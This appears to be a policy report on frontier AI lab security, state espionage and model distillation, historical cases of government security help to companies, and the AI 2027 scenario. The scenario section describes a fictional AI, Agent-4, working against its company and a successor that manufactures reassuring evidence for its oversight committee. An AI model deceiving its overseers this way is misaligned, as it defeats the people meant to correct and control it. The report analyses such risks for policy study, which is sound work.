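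The draft involves the government less than one might expect. The lab would follow the spy agencies' rules for secure rooms, which ban wireless devices and gaps in the walls and require shielding against electronic leakage. But the lab's own security chief would approve the site, and the company's top vetting tier would replace a government clearance. This would remove one source of hold-up, since the government couldn't shut down a room just by withdrawing its approval. It would also leave the lab checking its own security, which is uncomfortable if the public bears much of the harm from a theft.

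### Where the labs stand

In February 2024 Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. He was fairly hopeful about the trend, because the Anthropic team had grown from two part-time people to a few dozen. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. If both are right, the labs have moved up by less than one level in two years, while their models have improved greatly.

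These are outside judgments rather than audits, and SL3 may be too high. In April 2026, unauthorized users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began, through access the company had given a contractor. RAND's SL3 calls for suppliers to be as secure as the lab itself, though reaching a model isn't the same as copying its weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also mentions that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

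SL3 can still be a sensible target for some models. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* defended it for the models of its time because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. To stop criminals, a lab needs good engineering more than help from the NSA. The argument gets weaker as a model becomes valuable enough for a state to make stealing it a top priority.

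Getting from SL3 to SL5 would take years. Ladish, citing an early version of RAND's work, said it could take up to five years of research and development, though he wasn't sure of the figure. The task force behind the draft standard began in March 2025 and has about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from the labs. It wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The first version of the standard covers only the parts that take a long time to put in place, such as buildings, chips and a vetting program.

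That schedule may be too slow to protect the kind of lab Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, one close to fully automating AI research. They note that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, and the Institute for Security and Technology thinks that on the default path, SL5 probably won't arrive before that kind of automation does. A lab could then spend its most valuable months with defenses built to stop criminals, and would have to accept whatever emergency help the government offered, on the government's terms. Avoiding that position is part of the reason to start on the buildings and chips now.

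But SL5 also slows research down. Under the draft, the systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights would sit in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. The draft acknowledges that this might rule out training one model across distant data centers. Researchers couldn't freely write and run code next to the weights, because all of it would first need to be tested and cryptographically signed.

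Ladish guesses that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, and he sees a tragedy of the commons in which the lab that pays for it falls behind the labs that don't. Public money or a rule for all labs would address this problem, but better intelligence about Chinese hackers would not. The government would therefore help by imposing a common obligation, which gives officials power over the whole industry without putting any of them inside a lab.

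### Why algorithmic secrets are harder to guard

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied RAND's framework for securing model weights to algorithmic secrets. At a workshop in May 2025, twenty experts rated attacks and defenses. The paper lists 44 attack vectors, most of them from the weights study. Six are specific to ideas, such as getting someone to reveal information in conversation, exploiting former employees and reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

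A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a lab can keep them on a few servers and watch for unusually large transfers, but an idea may be in the code, a slide deck, a chat thread and thirty people's memories at once. Participants in the workshop thought even a discovery as important as the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Staff also need many of these ideas to do their jobs, while most staff can use a model without being able to copy its weights.

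The value of such ideas is easier to estimate than the chance of losing them. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months, which amounts to an eightfold reduction over two years. A rival two years behind on algorithms that stole all of these gains could in theory do eight times as much with the same chips, which would more than cancel the five-to-one American advantage in AI computing power. The true gain would be much smaller, because Chinese researchers discover many of the same methods themselves or learn them from published papers.

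A stolen idea is also useless to someone without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. A spy who stole the technique before publication would not have had a working model, but could have used it to improve every later model. Export controls on chips therefore make stolen secrets less useful without requiring officials to be posted at a lab.

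The main defense is to split research into compartments so that few people know the whole. At the third of the five levels for algorithmic secrets, a lab labels documents by sensitivity, monitors staff for signs of betrayal and bans personal devices from AI research. At the fourth, it restricts foreign travel, requires staff to report relationships and lets them work remotely only from approved places. At the fifth, people working on the most sensitive secrets need government clearances or the equivalent, nobody works from home, and the lab may provide living quarters on site. No one may belong to more than one of the top compartments, which seriously hinders research because researchers often make progress by combining ideas.

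Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some measures at the top two levels may be impossible without government help. Their experts agreed about the danger from insiders but disagreed about how to secure buildings. Most of those with an intelligence background considered soundproofing and electronic shielding essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. A lab that asks the NSA for advice will probably be told that both are essential.

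Labs can do much to protect themselves without help from a government agency. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. Fixing these weaknesses costs little and gives the government no leverage over the labs.

The best public example of a leak involves an insider. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to Feith, Ding stole over 2,000 pages of Google's confidential AI documents while secretly setting up a company in China. Only the state could prosecute him, but a conviction doesn't return the secrets. Google could have done more to prevent the theft through its own controls on access and copying.

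### The public record in 2026

Most of the public accusations against China concern distillation. The White House memo of April 2026 described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy the abilities of American models. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), published the same month, called China a "fast-following adversary" that hopes to overtake the United States by 2030. Distillation suits a fast follower because it can keep a company close behind the leader, but a model that learns only from a rival's answers will have trouble passing that rival.

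On July 21 the House Intelligence Committee heard from several former officials. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under President George W. Bush, as saying China's main spy agency would now be looking at frontier labs. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said the focus on terrorism after 2001 had diverted resources from tracking Chinese spies in American companies. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, criticized the Trump administration for loosening controls on chip exports to China.

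The witnesses mostly argued that the government was doing too little. The White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI, but it hasn't set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research. This suggests that, at least as of July, the state was not eager to take a larger role inside the labs. Labs also have reason to be careful about depending on this help, because no agency has a clear duty to keep providing it.

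The September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA named MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai as well as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. According to Defense One, the companies targeted models including Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and tried to take the best abilities of each. They sent requests through the American labs' own interfaces, through cloud providers and through resellers that hide who the customer is, spreading them out so that no single provider would see the pattern. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered it.

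The advisory's figure of billions of tokens doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained. RAND repeats a rumor that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on more than ten terabytes of data. If that was mostly text, it would be at least two trillion tokens, and ten billion extracted tokens would be at most half a percent of that. But a token from a frontier model can be worth far more than one from a random web page, because it may be part of a worked solution to a hard problem.

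In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that went further than the agencies. It found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data on which Chinese models train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give more credit to Chinese research, and think better algorithms explain at least part of how DeepSeek competed with leading American models on about a tenth of the computing power. These explanations can both be true, but measuring the share that comes from distillation would require training the same model with and without American outputs. The Chinese companies are in the best position to run that test, but they are also the least likely to publish the result.

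American labs also have a commercial interest in these accusations, since they would benefit if the government punished their cheaper Chinese competitors. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation in February, months before the agencies did. The advisory still counts for more than a company's complaint, because three agencies publicly named six firms. But the labs hold the records of who asked their models what, so the government probably relied on the labs for much of the evidence.

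None of this documents a Chinese theft of frontier weights. But a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, *America's Superintelligence Project*, claimed that spies had almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs. It relied heavily on interviews with lab insiders and people from the national security world, many of them unnamed. Outsiders can't question the unnamed sources or see what they saw, and the claim supports the report's case for a national project.

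The claim is still plausible. If the labs are at SL3, then by definition they can't reliably stop a leading state's standard operations, and such a state can run more than 100 of those a year. Suppose that China made ten independent attempts on a lab, each with a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 89 percent. If China did the same to three labs, its chance of getting into all of them would be about 71 percent. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate why it is much safer to claim that China could get into at least one lab than that it could get into every lab.

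"Penetrated" could also mean anything from having an informant in the sales department to having a full copy of the weights. If China had regular access to the newest weights, its companies would have less reason to distill American models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. But a spy agency might keep stolen weights to itself to protect its source, so the distillation campaigns are only weak evidence against a theft.

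This uncertainty affects bargaining. An official who tells a lab that it has been penetrated may be right but unable to show the proof to anyone without a clearance. The lab must then either trust the official or run a risk it can't measure. Having some cleared employees who could examine the evidence would strengthen the lab's position, though their clearances would give the government another kind of leverage.

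### Different thefts, different leverage

Labs need the least government help against distillation. Feith recommends stricter identity checks, limits on use, better detection of coordinated accounts and faster cutoffs, all of which a lab can introduce itself. The three steps in the September advisory are also mostly work for the labs: detect the campaigns, change how models respond to them, and share intelligence with other organizations. The labs have the logs, so officials have to ask them what China is copying.

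Labs can't punish a company in China for copying their models. The House Homeland Security Committee recommends penalizing illicit extraction, which would not put officials inside the labs. If the government stopped providing this help, a lab could still run its own checks on customers. The state would gain influence mainly if the labs neglected those checks. Each lab has a reason to do less checking than would be best for the country, because strict identity rules annoy paying customers and a company blocked from copying one lab's model can move to a lab with looser rules. Officials could then justify a rule about whom all the labs may serve.

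Much of the cost of protecting model weights is in buildings, chips and network design, which a lab would keep after a dispute with the government, but reaching SL5 may also require a steady supply of intelligence about new attacks.

The state's position is strongest on leaks by staff, because preventing them requires continuous vetting and counterintelligence, for which private substitutes are weak. But these measures also affect the people a lab most needs to keep. At a House hearing in June, some witnesses warned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). If officials treated family ties to China as a reason to reject someone, a lab could lose good researchers, some of them perhaps to Chinese competitors. Feith wants a more gradual arrangement that starts with voluntary help and places stronger obligations on companies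 that receive classified information, sensitive contracts or other government access. Under this arrangement, a lab would give up some independence in exchange for better intelligence.

The balance between these problems will probably shift as models improve. Thiergart and colleagues expect that a lab close to automating AI research will get more value from using its best models internally than from selling them. A model that customers cannot query is safe from ordinary distillation, but its weights and the methods behind it become more attractive to spies. Labs have the most trouble protecting these without the government's help.

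## Earlier cases of government security help to private companies

American companies have taken help from security agencies for decades, and declassified files, court rulings and former staff have revealed many of the terms. The help ranged from a technical review of one product to an entire plutonium industry built at public expense. How much freedom a company lost depended little on how much help it received and more on whether it had another business to fall back on.

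### IBM and the Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer, so that a thief who tapped the line couldn't copy a message authorizing a payment and resend it. Meanwhile, the National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency now called NIST, was looking for a standard way to protect the government's unclassified data. The bureau asked for outside designs even though the NSA was the obvious designer. *Standing the Test of Time* (Landau 2000) attributes this to concern that anyone who learned to crack a public NSA design might then be able to attack the agency's secret ones. The bureau chose IBM's design and had the NSA evaluate it.

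The NSA gave Walter Tuchman, the head of IBM's team, a security clearance and worked with the team on the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Two changes from IBM's original design made people suspicious. The key, the secret number that unlocks a message, had 56 bits instead of 64, so trying every possible key took 1/256 of the work. IBM had also changed the S-boxes, eight small tables that each replace six bits with four. They are the only nonlinear part of DES, and if they were linear, simple algebra would break it.

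Critics suspected that the NSA had planted a trapdoor in the Data Encryption Standard that only it could use. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff report, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), cleared the agency of tampering. It found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but that IBM had made all the decisions. IBM gave a different reason for the shorter key, repeated by Landau, which was that its engineers wanted eight of the 64 bits for error checking. The Senate staff's version probably deserves more weight because they interviewed people on both sides and read private papers, though they published only a summary of a classified study.

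Coppersmith (1994), who helped design the S-boxes, finally explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that they were designed to resist differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, an attacker picks two messages that differ in a known way, gets the target machine to encrypt both, and compares the results. The operation DES uses to mix in the key cancels out in the comparison, so the attacker can follow the difference through the cipher without knowing the key. If an S-box usually turns one input difference into the same output difference, the pattern reveals parts of the key.

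IBM's team designed each S-box so that, of the 32 possible pairs of inputs with a given difference, no more than eight produce the same output difference. Each S-box that the difference reaches therefore cuts the probability of the attacker's predicted pattern by at least three quarters, and a message goes through 16 rounds of S-boxes. The attack still works in theory, but it requires more than a million gigabytes of messages chosen by the attacker.

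IBM knew all this by 1974. After talks with the NSA, it kept the design rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique and weakened America's lead over other countries in cryptography. Outside researchers published the technique only around 1990. At a public workshop in 1977, experts complained that they couldn't fully assess DES without the design rules. IBM could reply only that the NSA had asked it not to discuss them, so it couldn't prove that its product was strong.

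Accounts differ on what IBM got in return. At a conference in 2011, the NSA's Dickie George said "We had to change the S-boxes" to make them strong enough (Route Fifty, *NSA reveals its secret*, 2011). According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, Tuchman said he had changed them to meet a security requirement he hadn't known about. Coppersmith gave IBM's own team more of the credit. If George is right, the NSA gave IBM knowledge it could not have bought from anyone else. If IBM already had that knowledge, the agency mainly contributed its approval, and got a secret and a shorter key in exchange.

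IBM could have refused, since the NSA didn't own any of the company and the bank still wanted IBM's encryption. But the bureau relied on the NSA's judgment, so if IBM had refused, it would probably have lost the federal standard. The government also controlled exports. In an online discussion of a book on the history of cryptography, Levy (2001) recalls that companies couldn't export mass-market software with DES until late 1999.

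The NSA was stronger at first, because DES had a key short enough that the agency could hope to break it one day, and the best private cryptographers were keeping the agency's secrets. That advantage later faded. Levy had the strong impression, which "high government officials" confirmed, that the agency had underestimated how widely DES would spread and later regretted allowing it with only the short key as a limit. The NSA had also helped create its own competition. Schneier's *The Legacy of DES* credits the standard with creating academic cryptography, because the first generation of researchers learned the subject by trying to break it.

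DES's short key stayed secure for longer than critics had feared. Most scientists consulted by the Senate staff thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years. It lasted about twenty, until a $250,000 machine found a key in 56 hours in 1998. By then DES was the most widely used encryption in the world, so IBM's deal looks good commercially. The deal is also the closest precedent for the NSA's interest in AI research on encryption in 2026.

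### Google and the classified briefings

In January 2010, Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it, mainly to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. Three weeks later, Nakashima (2010) reported that Google was finalizing an agreement for the NSA to help analyze the attack. According to LinuxSecurity, the two sides designed the agreement so that they could share information without violating Google's privacy policies or communications law. If so, Google could set limits even while it was recovering from a break-in.

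The NSA also dealt with Google through the Enduring Security Framework, a partnership that had started at the end of 2008. Two or three times a year, chief executives of technology and defense companies received one-day top-secret clearances for classified briefings in Washington. At a session in spring 2010, officials told them, "We can turn your computer into a brick" (NPR's *Cyber Briefings 'Scare The Bejeezus' Out Of CEOs* (2012)). The officials meant that an attacker could ruin a computer by rewriting its firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. Manufacturers already knew about the design flaw but hadn't realized that anyone could use it this way, and they then fixed it.

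The companies got to keep the repair. They couldn't have bought this help elsewhere, because the briefings covered some of the NSA's own cyberweapons.

The NSA wanted cooperation from companies in return for its help. In a 2012 email exchange, its director, Keith Alexander, explained the process to Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman (Schmidt and Alexander, 2012). Engineers from the companies first agreed on security principles, and then the agency briefed the chief executives on the threats "to seek their commitment" to carry out the principles. Alexander wanted Schmidt to attend a briefing on mobile phones in August and called Google's part in the work essential. Schmidt replied that he was unlikely to be in California that week. According to people who spoke to The Information, officials at the briefings also asked executives how they would help the government in a major cyber war.

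A one-day clearance leaves a chief executive poorly placed to judge an alarming claim, because the executive can't freely share the evidence with the company's experts. NPR quotes an official as saying, "We scare the bejeezus out of them." In the firmware case, the fear was justified and the fix was cheap. An AI lab that let government staff in because of a similar warning would be taking a bigger risk.

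Alexander had more to lose from a refusal than his tone suggests. Federal computers ran on commercial software, so the NSA couldn't protect them without companies like Google. In December 2011 he told Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, that he valued Brin's insights as "a key member of the Defense Industrial Base". The compliment put Google, which made most of its money from advertising, in the same category as missile makers.

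The public learned little about any of this at the time. On the day the Google agreement was first reported, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, asked the NSA for its records on the relationship. The agency refused to confirm or deny that it had any. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in May 2012, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (reproduced on FindLaw). The court held that any relationship with a private company is an "activity" of the NSA and that a 1959 law lets the agency keep all its activities secret. This applied whether Google or the NSA had initiated contact.

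The judges added that companies might hesitate to contact the agency if they knew the contact could become public. They were probably right, and an AI lab with nervous customers abroad has the same reason to value secrecy. But secrecy also keeps customers, investors and most of Congress from judging what a company gave up, and it can hurt the company later if the relationship is exposed. Emails between Google and the agency came out after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's spying in 2013. *Emails Reveal Close Google Relationship with NSA* (Leopold, 2014) found the ties far cozier than technology executives had implied.

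Snowden's documents also showed that the NSA, which had helped defend Google, had been collecting data from the private links between Google's data centers overseas. Google responded by speeding up its work to encrypt those links, and it had the engineers and the money to shut the agency out. On balance, Google was about as independent after the episode as before, with better defenses and a damaged reputation.

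### DuPont and the state monopoly on atomic energy

The Manhattan Project, America's secret effort to build an atomic bomb, needed plutonium, which nobody had ever made on an industrial scale. In October 1942 General Leslie Groves, the project's head, asked the chemical company DuPont to take charge of production. He told its executives that no other company could do the job, an admission that gave away most of the government's bargaining power. According to OSTI's *DuPont Company*, a Department of Energy history, DuPont sent some of its best engineers to review the science for a week. They concluded that regular production in 1945 was possible if everything went well, but that the odds were poor.

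DuPont used its bargaining strength to ask for control and protection instead of money. The government paid all its costs and covered it against any losses, and the company insisted on running the whole job, with the Chicago scientists in a subordinate role. In return, it gave the government every patent from the work. Its fee was one dollar, which the government paid in full soon after Japan's defeat. Because the contract's term hadn't run out, auditors asked for 33 cents back, according to a passage from Groves's memoir quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*.

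DuPont's executives remembered joining the Manhattan Project as a patriotic decision, and Hagley's *DuPont Company Manhattan Project records* gives patriotism as their only reason. But critics had called DuPont one of the "merchants of death" after the First World War, and its executives also didn't want to be accused of war profiteering again. Taking no profit helped protect them from that charge, and the company could afford it because its nylon and paint business was healthy.

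That business also let DuPont leave. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, and said it would stay only until the end of October 1946. The secretary of war pleaded with it to continue, but DuPont declined and General Electric took over. In 1950 the government needed new reactors and asked DuPont to come back. The company demanded full responsibility for the design and construction, and a letter from President Truman confirming that the work mattered to national security. It got both, along with another one-dollar fee (Time's *How to Make a Buck*), and ran the new plant until 1989.

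While DuPont was leaving, Congress made atomic energy a state monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission ownership of nearly all the material that can fuel a bomb and of the plants that make it. It also barred patents on atomic weapons. Under the act's "born secret" rule, as people call it, information about weapons, bomb material and atomic power was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist had thought of it at home.

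Even with a monopoly on nuclear production, the US government needed companies. General Electric ran Hanford and Union Carbide ran much of Oak Ridge because they had the engineers. This fits bargaining theory, which holds that buying an asset achieves little if only the seller can operate it, and it complicates current calls for a Manhattan Project for AI.

Congress loosened the government's nuclear monopoly in 1954, allowing private companies to own and run reactors under license, hold patents on civilian uses and get access to some of the secrets. Rivalry with another state, which had helped justify the monopoly in 1946, was part of the reason. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949, so secrecy was no longer keeping the technology from the main rival, and the US government wanted American companies to lead in nuclear power. The companies then wanted the same protection DuPont had asked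 for. In 1957 Congress capped their liability for an accident at $560 million and committed the government to covering $500 million of that.

The government later tried to get similar "born classified" control over cryptography, as Diffie and Landau recount. In the late 1970s, the NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could hold back sensitive research for up to five years, with prison for people who published anyway. The bill never became law. By then banks were buying encryption and university researchers were publishing on it, whereas atomic energy had no civilian customers in 1946. It seems to be much easier for a state to take over a technology before a market for it exists.

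### Cleared defense contractors

Roughly 10,000 American companies hold a facility clearance, the government's approval to do classified work. To get one, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it and show that it needs access to classified information. Its senior managers need personal clearances. The company must also appoint a security officer, watch for disloyal employees, report suspicious contacts with foreigners and let government inspectors in.

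In exchange, the company gets access to classified contracts, background checks at public expense and warnings about foreign spies. It can refuse any of the conditions, but only by giving up the classified work. It also has little protection if officials change their minds. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 case about a laborer at a submarine base, the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a security clearance and that the decision belongs mainly to the executive branch. Once a contractor has invested in classified work, officials could therefore demand new concessions by threatening to withdraw its access.

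The rules on foreign ownership can affect who sits on a company's board. Officials consider whether a foreign investor has the power to influence the company in a way that could expose secrets, even if the investor has never used it. If the investor owns shares but can't choose a director, the board may only have to promise formally to keep the investor away from classified work. If the investor has a seat on the board, the company has to add outside directors whom the government approves. If foreigners control the company, they may have to give their votes to American citizens with security clearances and keep little more than the profits. BAE Systems, a British company, runs its large American subsidiary under a special agreement of this kind, though it keeps some seats on the subsidiary's board.

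Frontier labs also have foreign investors. OpenAI has taken money from an Abu Dhabi fund and Anthropic from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Small stakes without board seats would probably need only the mildest remedy. Still, a lab that wanted a clearance would have to show officials who owns it and who can influence it, and might have to turn down some future investors.

Defense contractors have a weak bargaining position because they depend on one buyer. Lockheed Martin gets nearly three quarters of its sales from the US government, and it needs the government's permission to sell fighter jets to anyone else. If the Pentagon cancels a program, the factory built for it has no other use. The Pentagon can also make bidders compete for better terms before it awards a contract.

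After the award, the government often depends on the company. A new fighter takes well over a decade to develop, so the government can't easily switch suppliers, and for the F-35 it didn't secure all the technical data it would need to maintain the aircraft itself. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that the number of large aerospace and defense contractors had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. Its officials had encouraged contractors to merge when budgets shrank after the Cold War. The government can also depend on smaller suppliers. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that TransDigm, which makes aircraft parts, had earned excess profits on 46 of 47 sampled parts, many of which no other company supplied.

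The state decides which companies can become cleared contractors, who may own them and what they may export, while the suppliers have much of the power over price and schedule. If an AI lab became a cleared contractor, officials might similarly control who works on its most sensitive models and who invests in it, yet still have to pay whatever it charges and wait until it delivers. A race with China would strengthen the lab's bargaining position, because the government would have less time to bring in a replacement.

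### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

Hanford cost DuPont's shareholders almost nothing, so DuPont could give away the patents. Private investors have paid for most of what the frontier labs have built, and they expect a return. A lab that gave the government its discoveries for a dollar would in effect be giving away the company. The government would have to let the lab keep the commercial rights or buy out its investors at an enormous price, and neither option would give officials the uncomplicated control they had over plutonium.

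The labs also have more than a billion users together. Unlike Lockheed Martin, a lab could lose all its Pentagon contracts and still have a business. Congress made atomic energy secret when hardly anyone outside the government was using it, but classifying a popular AI model would take it away from hospitals, banks and schools. Google's experience is a better guide than either of these cases, including to the risk that foreign customers will leave if they think a lab is too close to American intelligence agencies.

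DuPont's easy exit is the part of this history that applies least to AI labs. Plutonium was a sideline that the company was glad to drop, and General Electric took over the work. A frontier lab has no equivalent of DuPont's nylon business to return to, so it can't simply hand its work to another company if officials make that work unpleasant enough. Google is in a better position than OpenAI or Anthropic because search advertising could support it for a long time.

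Technical expertise has also shifted from the government to companies. In 1978 the National Science Foundation considered the NSA the only part of the government with real skill in cryptography, and few people outside the government had any. IBM had to take the agency's advice partly on trust. The NSA still knows more than any lab about how foreign spies operate, but the labs know far more about training models, so officials who want to control an AI method would often need the lab to explain it first.

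The earlier cases also unfolded slowly. IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis out of print for about 16 years. Few AI secrets are likely to last that long when the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind. Even a top-secret clearance can take longer than three months. The slow pace gave both sides time to correct mistakes. Academics caught up with the NSA over two decades, and Congress reconsidered its atomic monopoly after eight years. If superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, as Segal suggests, a lab or government that accepts bad terms now may not get a chance to renegotiate them.

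## Scenarios and tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence

No frontier lab has gone from a first security contract to government control, so some researchers have explored that sequence through fiction or tabletop exercises. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), a month-by-month story published that April. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

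AI 2027 is a scenario by Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies and decide what each would do next. The scenario is meant as a prediction, not a recommendation. The exercises aren't independent support for it, because the same group ran them.

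### From a defense contract to a joint committee

The leading American lab in the story is a fictional company called OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. In late 2026 the Pentagon begins buying cyber work, data analysis and research from OpenBrain under a flexible type of defense contract. Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't confident about the type of contract, but the choice matters because the government gets most of its later powers over the lab by amending this contract, without asking Congress for a new law.

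In the scenario, OpenBrain has a model by early 2027, Agent-2, that triples the speed of its research on algorithms. The lab keeps the model to itself, and only about 200 employees, 50 officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do. In February the company briefs the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the government's AI testing institute, because the executive branch is "basically the only actor that can stop them now" and might find out anyway. Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed to stop the company.

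OpenBrain also wants things from the White House, which can cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down its competitors. Security help is therefore part of a larger bargain, and the lab may accept intrusive security terms to get something it wants more.

After the briefing, someone in the cabinet suggests nationalizing OpenBrain. The president's advisers from the technology industry object that this would ruin the company's ability to produce valuable AI, and the president only adds security requirements to its contract. The requirements come too late to stop Chinese hackers, who use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and copy roughly 4 percent of the model from each, slowly enough to avoid a spike in traffic. They have the whole model in under two hours. The White House then puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team.

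Starting in May, the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the lab's models. Most employees get one quickly. Some employees lose their access or their jobs, including foreigners, people with suspect political views, and people sympathetic to AI safety, who officials fear will talk to the press. The vetting misses one spy, who isn't Chinese.

Losing these people does OpenBrain little harm, because AI does most of the work by then. In the story, most of the company's staff can't usefully contribute after June 2027, so whoever controls the models and the data centers controls nearly everything of value. This weakens one of the more reassuring conclusions of bargaining theory, that a government that seized a lab would still have to bargain with a few hundred researchers who could resign.

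But as OpenBrain loses independence from the government, its closeness to the state also gives it power over its competitors. In July its American rivals lobby for rules to slow it down, but fail because the president backs OpenBrain. In August officials wiretap OpenBrain's employees, but they also draw up a plan to take the rivals' data centers under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent.

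In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. Officials, who were already worried that OpenBrain had become too powerful, expand the contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. They also consider replacing the chief executive but back off after employees protest. Their retreat is one of the less convincing moments in the story, because those employees no longer do much of the research, although the protests could still embarrass a president.

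The story then splits into two endings, and the committee votes six to four in both. In the race ending, it votes to keep using Agent-4, partly because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4's successor works out what evidence would reassure the committee and makes sure that evidence appears. The officials have a formal say over the lab but depend on the AI for information.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down only after finding more evidence against it, and the company loses its lead. To restore that lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five main trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this soft nationalization. It works only because the companies' leaders don't sue and accept token payments for their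 chips, in return for a place in the merged project. The result resembles the single national project that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024.

The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Its members worry that others will seize control first. An executive might reason that he has to act before the president orders the AIs to be loyal to him personally, and the president might reason the same way about the executive. The committee therefore rewrites the AI's instructions so that orders approved by the whole committee outrank orders from any one leader. Members can also read the logs of each other's conversations with the model. In Hart's terms, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out now depends on whose orders the model has learned to obey, and a contract between officials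 and executives offers little protection if someone can secretly change the model's instructions.

In this version, a small group drawn from both the company and the state ends up with the power, so neither side clearly wins. Everyone else has less power, including Congress and America's allies. For example, OpenBrain had promised to share its models with Britain's testing institute before deploying them, but it counted only public releases as deployment, so the institute never saw the important ones.

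### The security forecast

*Security Forecast*, by one of the co-authors (Dean, 2025), also estimates how well each side would protect itself. It applies RAND's five security levels separately to model weights and to algorithmic secrets. A lab reaches a level for weights if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from copying them within two months. The test for secrets is much stricter. It covers the most valuable 10 kilobytes (about three pages of text) of the past month's findings, and the lab fails if more than a tenth of that leaks.

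| Date | US lab's level for weights | US lab's level for secrets | Staff with broad access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 (perhaps 3 at Google) | An amateur might succeed | About 1,000 |
| 2026 | 3 | Below 3 | About 2,000 |
| First half of 2027, after the theft | 4 | Below 5 | About 200 |
| Late 2027 | About 5 | Below 5 | About 100 |
| 2028 | 5 | 5 | Under 100 |

Dean expects that raising the security of model weights from level 3 to level 5 would take about a year, even if the government made it a top priority. The task force behind the draft SL5 standard envisions a much slower process of two or three years. In the scenario, China reaches level 5 a few months before the United States because it has already brought its AI research together in one place and fears American sabotage.

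The forecast relies partly on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops on AI security. The respondents largely agreed that a lab would need government help to reach SL5, and that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. People who attend such workshops may be more worried than others in their field, but RAND reached the same conclusion about SL5 from its interviews.

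Dean's estimates for insiders are just as important for bargaining. He starts by assuming that 0.5 percent of the people with broad access are leaking to the other side, roughly the rate of spies among the top 1,000 people on the Manhattan Project, and has the rate peak at 1 percent in 2026. At that peak, a lab with 2,000 such people would have about 20 compromised employees. Limiting access to 200 people removes most of the problem, and a lab can do this if AI does the research. Automation could therefore replace some of the vetting that a lab would otherwise need from the government, but not all of it, since Dean still expects at least one spy among the 200.

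### Three labs instead of one

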